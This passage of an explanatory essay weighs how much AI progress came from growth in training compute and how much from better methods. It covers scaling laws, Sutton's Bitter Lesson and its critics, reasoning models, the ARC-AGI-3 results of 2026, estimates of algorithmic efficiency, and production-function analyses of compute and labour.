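This comes close to adding compute while holding ideas fixed, and the extra compute brought no improvement. Coates and colleagues suspected that networks of this size might need new algorithms. Substantial tuning improved the larger network's scores only slightly. One poor result at one size is weak evidence, but it shows that a larger network is not automatically better.

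### How fast training compute has grown

OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly in step with the falling price of computing. From 2012 to 2018 it doubled every 3.4 months and grew 300,000-fold. Most of this growth came from researchers paying to use more chips at once, rather than from better chips.

OpenAI also listed important results that had needed little compute. One was the Transformer, a network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google designed in 2017 to translate sentences. Earlier translation networks processed a sentence one word at a time, whereas a Transformer compares all the words at once, so a GPU can process them together. Vaswani's team reported that the smaller version translated English into German better than Google's previous system, with about a seventh of the training compute. Because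 the translations improved with less compute, the improvement must have come from the method. Almost every large language model now uses a version of this design.

Growth in training compute has slowed from its 2012 to 2018 pace. In its November 2026 update of *Trends in AI*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Together these give roughly fivefold growth, most of it from spending. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI expected growth in laboratories' total compute to slow, because each tenfold increase adds about a year to the time needed to build the data centres, power plants and chip factories.

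### The Bitter Lesson and two replies

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, drew on this history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) to argue that researchers usually plan as if their compute will stay the same. If it did, the best way to improve a program would be to build in what people know about the task. This helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying. But compute keeps getting cheaper, and the programs that perform best in the end rely on search and learning, two general methods that can use any amount of compute. Built-in knowledge makes a program more complicated and so less able to benefit from more compute.

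Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, statistical models that used more computation outperformed programs built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. He concluded that researchers should build into AI systems only methods of discovery, not what people have already discovered.

Sutton's argument is about which ideas to look for, and it still leaves researchers needing ideas as well as compute. He wrote that speech recognition improved when compute became available and "a means was found to put it to good use", and someone had to think of that means. However, he cites only successes, and a fair test would also count failures such as evolved virtual creatures. These use a general method that can absorb any amount of compute, yet their behaviour hardly advanced in the 19 years after Sims's experiments.

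The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the following week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had designed the convolutional network so that it would not have to learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. Because of this design, AlexNet's first layer can apply the same 96 filters at 3,025 positions, and it needs only about 35,000 weights, 363 for each filter. With separate weights at every position, the layer would need about 105 million, more than the whole of AlexNet has.

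Brooks thought that people who praised learning over design had only moved the human work into choosing the architecture and collecting and labelling the data, which he called "sleight of hand". He also complained that networks needed far more examples than people do, that Moore's law was slowing, and that a self-driving car's computers used 2,500 watts while a brain uses 20.

Later work supports part of Sutton's argument and part of Brooks's. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied a Transformer to images. Their model had much less built-in knowledge of how images work than a convolutional network has. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks when both were trained on 1.3 million images, and as well or better when both were trained on 300 million. Built-in knowledge helped when data were scarce but not when they were plentiful, as Sutton would expect. But people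 had designed the Transformer and gathered the 300 million images, as Brooks would point out. His argument about labour is limited, though, because people do this work once and can then use the same design for thousands of tasks, whereas an expert system needed new rules for each one.

Sara Hooker, then at Google, raised a different objection in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks had existed for decades before a suitable chip, the GPU, came out of the video-game industry. Coates and colleagues reshaped their network to fit the GPU, and the Transformer spread partly because it uses GPUs efficiently. If Hooker is right, "more compute" means more of one kind of compute, and the record of methods that improved with it partly reflects which methods ran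 well on GPUs. A good idea that runs badly on them may look like a failure. Nobody can say how many such ideas there are, because testing them properly would require different chips.

### Scaling laws

Unlike these arguments, scaling laws quantify how much language models improve with extra compute. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. If it gives the correct token a probability *p*, its error on that token is −ln *p*, and its *loss* is the average of these errors. A loss of 1.95 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one in seven.

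Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), trained Transformers of many sizes and found that the loss fell along smooth curves. With a suitable model size and enough data, the loss was proportional to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is training compute, so ten times as much compute cut it by about 11 per cent. The shape of the network mattered little. They advised developers to use most of any increase in compute to train a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times as large but trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

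Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the cost of having too small a model, and the third is the cost of having too little text. Their published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

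The formula can be related to compute because training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working back through the network to calculate the corrections takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used almost as much compute, but with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on a broad test of academic knowledge, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher. Since compute was nearly equal, the gain came from a better idea of how to divide it between model size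 and training text.

#### What ten times more compute buys

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI found in 2024 that the published constants did not fit the original data well. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Starting from Chinchilla, a developer with ten times the compute could spend it in three ways:

| Use of the extra compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from the formula |
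|---|---|---|---|
| None (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 |
| Larger model only | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.929 |
| More text only | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 1.931 |
| Both, by √10 each | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 |

The even split is best, but it lowers the loss by less than 3 per cent. The typical probability of the correct token rises from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent. The gain is larger relative to the removable part of the loss, the part above *E*, which shrinks by a third. Halving that part takes about fifty times more compute.

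Scaling laws are much better evidence than the contest results because the model design stays the same while size and data change. They show that more compute reliably lowers prediction error, provided the data grow too. If later models had been trained on only 1.4 trillion tokens, as Chinchilla was, no model of any size could have reached a prediction error below 1.89.

Text is limited. By the 20-to-1 rule, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs about 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. That is 7.3 times as much, enough for a run with about 53 times the compute (7.3²). If compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that scale in about two and a half years. They can reuse text a few times with little loss, or have models generate more, but then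 the simple formula no longer applies.

### From prediction to ability

Loss is an imperfect measure of general ability. Most tokens in ordinary text can be predicted from grammar and common phrases alone, so a model might lower its average loss without reasoning any better. A small drop in average loss can also hide a large improvement on the few tokens that are hard to predict.

The best early evidence that scale produces new abilities came from GPT-3, which Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2020. They trained eight models of similar design on the same amount of text. Even after seeing examples, the model with 13 billion parameters added two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time. The model with 175 billion parameters, which used about 13 times the compute, got all the two-digit sums right and 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. Compute was therefore a driver of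 this ability, which nobody had programmed into either model.

Such jumps can mislead, because a steady improvement can look like a sudden new ability on a test that gives no partial credit. If a model gets each step of a ten-step answer right 80 per cent of the time, it gets the whole answer right 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, it gets the whole answer right 35 per cent of the time. The larger model is still more useful, but its new ability is less mysterious than it looks, and adding small numbers is far from strong AI.

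### Reasoning at run time

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The repeated attempts add compute during training, and the long reasoning adds compute each time the model runs.

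The Chinese company DeepSeek published the clearest account of the method in January 2025. It took a language model it had already trained and rewarded it only for correct answers and for following a set format. On a mathematics contest for American school students, the model's score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and its answers grew much longer. DeepSeek later said this reasoning training cost about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for the original model. The method thus produced a large gain with perhaps 5 per cent more training compute. But DeepSeek also reported that the method had failed on its smaller models, so its success seems to have depended on earlier spending on scale.

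When the model answered each question 64 times and gave the most common answer, its score rose further, to 86.7 per cent. Only the compute at run time had changed. In December 2024 François Chollet, who created a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on them, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute. That is about 1.6 points per doubling, so more run-time compute does improve answers, but a modest gain takes a large increase in compute.

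Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. Since reasoning models appeared, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Some of this difference may come from compute rather than better methods, because reasoning models use far more compute for each answer and the index does not adjust for that.

Reinforcement learning, like evolutionary search, needs a reliable test. A program can check a sum or run code, but checking whether advice was wise is much harder. Success in mathematics is therefore only limited evidence that the same method will produce general ability.

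### The tests of 2026

Chollet's ARC Prize foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure something more general. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, The Decoder's news report on the test's launch in March 2026, gives the score for each level as (human actions ÷ AI actions)², capped at 1. A model that takes 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1 per cent. People had solved every game, but no leading model scored as much as 1 per cent overall.

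The formula lowers a model's score for trying every move, but it doesn't count how much the model computes between moves, so a model can use brute force in its reasoning without a penalty. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* partly corrects for this by plotting scores against cost per task.

In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was 7.8 per cent. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning. But Anthropic did not explain the gain and had developed the model after the test's format became public, so it may have trained the model on similar puzzles. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results don't show how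 much of the gain came from compute and how much from method, and they leave some doubt about how general the improvement was.

A few days later OpenAI provided a much cleaner comparison. The official test software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of letting the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3 per cent, against the official 7.8. That is almost a fivefold rise, so OpenAI's "tripled" presumably refers to a different set of games. The model improved without extra training, so 7.8 per cent was far from the limit of what that amount of training compute could achieve.

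ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent in September, at a cost of $26,000, using software that lets a model carry its own notes forward. The same model scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own memory features, according to EconoTimes (2026). The gap between the two scores again comes from how people ran the model, not from its training. The improvement over the previous model could come from compute, methods or training on similar games.

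FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. Later models have solved far more of its hardest tier than the best models of mid-2025 could. This shows that language models can solve some problems this hard, but here too the results do not show which input was responsible for the improvement.

A high score does not yet mean that a model is competent at ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its capability index.

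### Whether scaling reaches strong AI

In a 2025 survey for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. Most respondents worked at universities, and they answered before the results of 2026. The question was about current approaches, so someone who expects one more invention on the scale of reasoning models could answer "unlikely" and still expect strong AI soon.

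LeCun has long argued that language models are the wrong design. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that machines must learn how the world works from video and other sensory data, using networks that predict what matters in a scene rather than every detail. He is arguing that new ideas are scarce, but his alternative would also need a great deal of compute.

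He has also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has an independent chance *e* of ruining the answer, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, this probability is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and almost zero for 10,000. The mathematics is right, but reasoning models often correct their mistakes, so the errors are neither independent nor final. The success of these models with very long answers is strong evidence against this argument, though not against the one about sensory data.

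Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, took a middle position in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thought the field was returning to research, this time with big computers. He doubted that scaling up a hundredfold would transform everything, because models still generalise much worse than people. Sutskever runs a company with less compute than its largest rivals, so he has an interest in this view being right.

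He added that research needs some compute but not the largest machine in the world, since AlexNet took two GPUs and the Transformer no more than 64. Those numbers cover the invention of each design, but learning what the Transformer could do took far more compute. GPT-3 used about 40,000 times as much as the original Transformer, a translation model from 2017.

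## How much progress came from compute and how much from better methods

GPT-3 used more compute than the original Transformer, but it also drew on three more years of research, so comparing the two cannot show what compute alone achieved. Researchers usually try to separate the effects of compute and methods by measuring how much less compute a later method needs for the same result. If a network designed in 2019 matches one from 2012 with a tenth of the operations, methods have become ten times as efficient, a gain researchers call *algorithmic progress*.

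Researchers can measure a better method by how much compute it saves. A method that halves the compute needed for a task helps as much as doubling the compute available. Multiplying the gain from better methods by the gain from more compute gives the growth in *effective compute*. For example, if a system uses ten times as many operations, and each does the work of five under the old method, its effective compute is fifty times greater. This calculation assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones, which now looks wrong for some of the most important methods.

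### Old programs on new computers

In 2013, Katja Grace compared the contributions of better algorithms and better hardware to progress in six fields, including chess, Go and physics simulation. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), for the board games she took estimates from earlier studies of how many rating points each doubling of hardware had added, and credited the rest of the improvement to software. Across the six fields, she concluded that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware. She thought these figures were probably optimistic, partly because people notice problems where progress is fast.

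Subtraction of this kind credits software with everything that hardware doesn't explain, including errors in the hardware estimate. Running old and new programs on the same machine is safer. Robert Bixby did this for mixed-integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities, such as the number of aircraft, must be whole numbers. On 1,892 such problems, successive releases of commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of about 700,000-fold. Hardware following Moore's law gained about 1,500-fold over the same period. Bixby headed a company that sold one of the programs, so he had a reason to show large gains. But he also stopped each search after 30,000 seconds, which understated the gain by making the oldest programs look faster than they were.

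A more direct test comes from SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better methods helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. Few experiments have changed each input separately. However, SAT problems are stated exactly and a program can check their answers, so the result is weak evidence about general ability.

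### Reaching AlexNet's accuracy again

Hernandez and Brown applied the same approach to neural networks. They trained image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and counted the operations each needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, 79.1 per cent in their version. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, and they estimated that efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Moore's law would have cut the cost of the operations 11-fold over those seven years.

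Different networks saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 11 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet, but each pass took more than twice as many operations, so it used 4.3 times less compute overall. The total improvement also depends on minor training choices. AlexNet improved almost not at all in the last third of its training, and stopping it earlier would have reduced the 44-fold improvement to 30-fold. Adjusting how quickly the later networks learned often changed their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

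Hernandez and Brown thought that their factor of 44 was probably too low, because their measurement starts with AlexNet. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet, and the figure might be enormous. A measure based on repeating old results always misses the ideas that first made those results possible.

Hernandez and Brown also combined the gains from better methods with those from hardware and spending. OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018. Efficiency had improved 25-fold by then, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where equal multiples count equally, compute supplied about 80 per cent of that growth. They warned that this estimate was more speculative than their measurements, because it applies an efficiency gain measured in image recognition to games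 and language.

In a smaller experiment in 2022, Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the digit-reading network that LeCun had described in 1989 and trained it with modern techniques. Ho and colleagues report that the error rate fell by 60 per cent without any increase in the network's size.

### Fitting performance to compute and date

Because retraining old networks is expensive, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead fitted a formula to published image-recognition results in 2022. They estimated that better methods halved the compute needed every nine months, much faster than Hernandez and Brown's estimate of every 16 months. They attributed 25 to 70 per cent of the improvement to algorithms, 30 to 55 per cent to compute and 10 to 30 per cent to data. The two estimates may differ partly because Erdil and Besiroglu's formula covered a range of accuracy levels, whereas Hernandez and Brown fixed accuracy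 at a level that later networks were not designed for.

Ho and colleagues did the same for language models, using 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from Hoffmann's scaling law, which predicts a model's error from its number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*, and added the publication date *Y*:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here *Y₀* is a reference year, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which methods improve. A later model performs like an older one that is larger and was trained on more text. If two models have the same size and were trained on the same amount of text, but the one published three years later makes smaller errors, then in the formula the difference comes from the publication date. Since training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given error halves every ln 2 / (*a*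 + *b*) years.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall of about 2.7-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implied that better methods gave a gain of about 22,000-fold, while compute itself grew about a million-fold. Compute therefore supplied nearly 60 per cent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues warned that they had not directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

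They also used *Shapley values*, a technique from game theory, to divide credit for the fall in error among the inputs. The credit a method gets can depend on whether it is changed before or after the compute, so the technique averages over all the orders. The older models below are recurrent networks (RNNs), which read text one word at a time, and LSTMs, which are RNNs with better memory.

| Comparison | Larger models and more text | Better methods |
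|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Overall, compute accounted for an estimated 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement. The share due to methods shrank in the later comparisons because developers had started to increase compute much faster, not because methods improved more slowly.

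The main difficulty with these fits is that later models are usually larger too, so the effects of date and size can easily be confused. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this kind of bias might reduce the estimated total gain from methods about tenfold. The formula also cannot represent a method that helps large models more than small ones.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

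In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one part at a time with an older version (ablation), and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same error. They tested the rule for adjusting parameters, the method of encoding each word's position, and several other parts. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half.

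The savings also overlapped, so a modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, rather than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the individual measurements. Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other papers: a factor of 2 for networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

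They looked for it by training LSTMs and Transformers at a series of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. After subtracting the error that no model can remove, they found that the LSTM's error fell in proportion to *C*^−0.067 and the Transformer's in proportion to *C*^−0.093, where *C* is training compute. The difference in exponents looks small, but it compounds. To match an LSTM trained with *C* operations, a Transformer needs a number proportional to *C*^(0.067/0.093), or *C*^0.72. Its advantage therefore grows as *C*^0.28 and nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The fitted curves give roughly these values:

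| LSTM's training compute (FLOP) | Saving from using a Transformer |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7-fold |
| 10^18 | 26-fold |
| 10^20 | 94-fold |
| 10^22 | 340-fold |

Most of the other improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. When the team reversed four later refinements of the Transformer at once, the exponent hardly changed.

The second improvement that depends on scale is the correction to Kaplan's advice on how to divide compute between model size and text. Kaplan's rule was almost harmless at the sizes he had tested, but it wasted more compute as models grew. At a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied three savings:

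- LSTM to Transformer: 352
- Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's: 3.7
- everything that saves the same proportion at any scale: 2.6

The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. This leaves a factor of only 6.5 unexplained. The first two items account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

This makes it harder to separate the contributions of compute and better methods. Suppose a laboratory moves from an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP to a Transformer trained with 10^22. The new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 7 if the laboratory adopts it before increasing compute, and by a factor of 340 if it adopts it afterward. The difference, a factor of nearly 50, exists only because both inputs changed. Shapley values can split it evenly between them, but that split is an accounting convention and doesn't show which input was responsible.

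Measured progress also depends on which method researchers use as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same design. Compared with LSTMs, these models appear to become about 63 per cent more efficient every year without any new invention, because the Transformer's advantage grows with size. Compared with a slightly simpler Transformer, their advantage stays at a factor of 2, so measured progress is zero. Earlier studies may therefore have credited steady invention with some progress that came from growth in compute.

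The benefits of better methods have not been equal either. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that someone limited to 10^16 FLOP might have gained only 20-fold from them over ten years, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law. Researchers with small computers are also less likely to discover better methods, because an idea that would cut the compute needed for a large run by a factor of hundreds may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small one.

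Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a formula to show how a shortage of compute could limit the gains from better methods. The usual model is *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute, so doubling either one doubles the result. They suggest an extreme alternative, min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. With *A* = 4 and *T* = 2, the result is 4. Doubling *A* leaves it at 4, because there is too little compute to use the better methods, while doubling *T* raises it to 16. If something like this is true, compute limits progress whenever methods are ahead of it.

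But Cunningham and colleagues also offer a different explanation. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. If this explanation is right, the connection between methods and scale reflects what researchers were looking for, and it could weaken.

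Cunningham and colleagues call Gundlach's evidence conclusive, which seems too strong. The largest experimental runs used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent, while holding the measured error at 10^16 FLOP fixed, moves the total from 3,360-fold to anywhere between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might also narrow the gap. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size, because the gap widened from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the tested range.

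### From 3 to 60 times a year

Newer estimates cover more than the initial training on text, and they differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues collect several. Whitfill and colleagues put progress at 3.5-fold a year for all training methods together, and Anson Ho estimated 10-fold in 2026. The highest prominent estimate comes from a 2025 article by AI governance researcher Aaron Scher, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

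| Estimate | What improved | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Matching AlexNet on images | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image recognition, statistical fit | 2.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, statistical fit | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Predicting text, known inventions only | 2.1-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | All training methods | 3.5-fold |
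| Ho, 2026 | All training methods | 10-fold |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up with an earlier model | 60-fold |

After three years, a 2.7-fold rate saves a factor of 20, while a 60-fold rate saves a factor of 216,000.

The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different results. Prediction error on ordinary text doesn't capture the gains from reasoning training, which made models much better at mathematics and programming. Ho and Arden Berg estimated that the change to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A measure that counts only training compute also leaves out the compute these models use when they reason at length to answer a question.

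Another reason is that catching up is easier than leading. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress in two ways. It looks for models that match an earlier model's ability with less compute, and it measures how much better later models are than earlier ones trained with similar compute, within a factor of √2 of a reference level. Developers who are catching up know the result is possible and can often train a small model on a larger one's answers. The small model's total doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. Developers may also train a small model on problems similar to those in the tests, which raises its score without making it as capable in general.

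If the 60-fold rate applied to the best models, they would have improved much faster than they have. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that scores on Epoch AI's capability index rise by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. If methods improved 60-fold a year and training compute grew fivefold, effective compute would grow 300-fold and the best score should rise by about 37 points a year, but it has been rising by about 14.

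The share of progress that came from better methods depends on how fast training compute grew. A rise of 14 points requires effective compute to grow about 8.6-fold a year. Better methods would account for a factor of only 1.7 if training compute grew fivefold, and for the whole 8.6 if it did not grow. Developers have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024, so nobody outside the laboratories can say which case is closer to the truth. The 15 points may also be too high, because the models with more compute were often newer and had better methods. If the true figure is lower, methods account for more of the progress.

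#### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are a rare example of ability rising while training compute fell. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI judged later that year that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute, whereas every earlier GPT had used more than the one before. GPT-5 was clearly better. OpenAI reported that it scored 85.7 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 71.4 per cent for GPT-4.5.

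GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 without using more training compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had found that reasoning training improved its models more than a larger initial training run did, and had applied it to a smaller model than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 could also reason at length before answering, so some of its advantage came from using more compute at run time.

The example shows that the size of the training run was not what limited OpenAI's models in mid-2025, but it is much weaker evidence that compute in general had stopped mattering. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a smaller final run could easily follow a larger programme of experiments. The comparison also does not rule out that GPT-5's methods would have benefited from a larger model, and Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with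 GPT-6.

### Five decades of compute and labour

All these estimates treat methods as something that simply improves with time. But people have to find them. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, put the people into the calculation and extended it over about five decades. They used a *production function*, the kind of formula that Hanson had wanted from Moravec:

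Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

*K* is the stock of computing power, *L* is the number of people doing relevant work, and *A* is their productivity. The exponents are *elasticities*, so a 1 per cent increase in compute raises output by about 0.2 per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in labour by about 0.8 per cent.

Douglas and Verstyuk set out to explain why the numbers of AI papers and patents had doubled only about every ten years while computing power had doubled about every two. The two rates fit together if output grows in proportion to computing power raised to the power 0.2. Ten years of growth multiplies computing power by about 32, and 32^0.2 = 2, so output doubles.

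They took the exponent from spending data instead of choosing it to fit this pattern. In 2017, American companies that sold scientific research and development spent about 80 per cent of their value added (their sales minus what they bought from other firms) on employees. Under standard economic assumptions, that share equals the elasticity of labour, which leaves 0.2 for compute. Douglas and Verstyuk then adjusted only the average level of *A* for each kind of output. The formula followed the papers and patents fairly well, and chess ratings and test scores somewhat less well. This is more impressive than fitting a curve with a freely chosen slope, but series that all grow steadily for decades will usually look alike.

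An invented example shows how an input can account for most of the growth even when its elasticity is low. Suppose that compute grows by 40 per cent a year, labour by 5 per cent, and productivity not at all:

- compute contributes 0.2 × 40 = 8 percentage points of growth
- labour contributes 0.8 × 5 = 4 percentage points

(Adding the percentages to get 12 per cent growth is an approximation. Multiplying the inputs gives 11.2 per cent.) Compute supplies two-thirds of the growth because it grows eight times as fast as labour. Yet adding 1 per cent to compute would achieve only a quarter as much as adding 1 per cent to labour. The claims that compute drove most of the progress and that researchers matter more could therefore both be true, because the first is about past growth and the second is about the effect of a small change now.

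The example also shows that the ratio of two years to ten holds only if the workforce hardly grows. Compute growing at 40 per cent a year would double output about every ten years on its own, but labour growing at 5 per cent a year would shorten that to six and a half years.

The historical result depends on several other assumptions. AI's share of all computing must have stayed about the same, because Douglas and Verstyuk measured American investment in computers of every kind. They doubt this themselves. Revenue at Nvidia, the main maker of GPUs, rose from 1 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18 per cent in 2022. Their labour figure is also broad, counting everyone the census classed as a computer scientist or systems analyst. Productivity must also have had no upward trend of its own. If researchers became more productive by building on earlier ideas, the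 formula credits compute and labour with growth they did not cause. Finally, papers and patents are poor measures of what AI systems can do. Their index of machine-learning test results doubled about every three years, much faster than the number of papers.

The elasticities also do not show which input was scarce. If wages take 80 per cent of the budget and compute takes the rest, a 1 per cent increase in labour costs four times as much as a 1 per cent increase in compute and adds four times as much output, so an extra dollar achieves the same either way. This result follows from the assumption that companies already spend their money in the best proportions, so the calculation cannot show whether they had too little compute or too few people for their money.

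The split also depends heavily on whose budget one uses. The figure of 0.2 describes American research companies in general, most of which do not spend their money on giant computers. For leading AI models, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Ben Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of development costs. If the rest is counted as compute, the same reasoning gives elasticities of about 0.67 for compute and 0.33 for labour. Compute growing at 40 per cent would then contribute 27 points of growth, and labour growing at 5 per cent would contribute fewer than 2. A 1 per cent increase in compute would achieve twice as much as a 1 per cent increase in labour. Both calculations assume that the elasticities stay the same however far the inputs grow, which requires that compute can always partly replace researchers.

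## Evolutionary search joined to language models, 2020 to 2026

For decades, evolutionary search needed enormous numbers of trials and rarely produced useful software. Around 2022, researchers began letting language models propose changes to programs instead of making the changes at random. The number of trials fell sharply, and some of the results were new to mathematicians and engineers.

### AutoML-Zero

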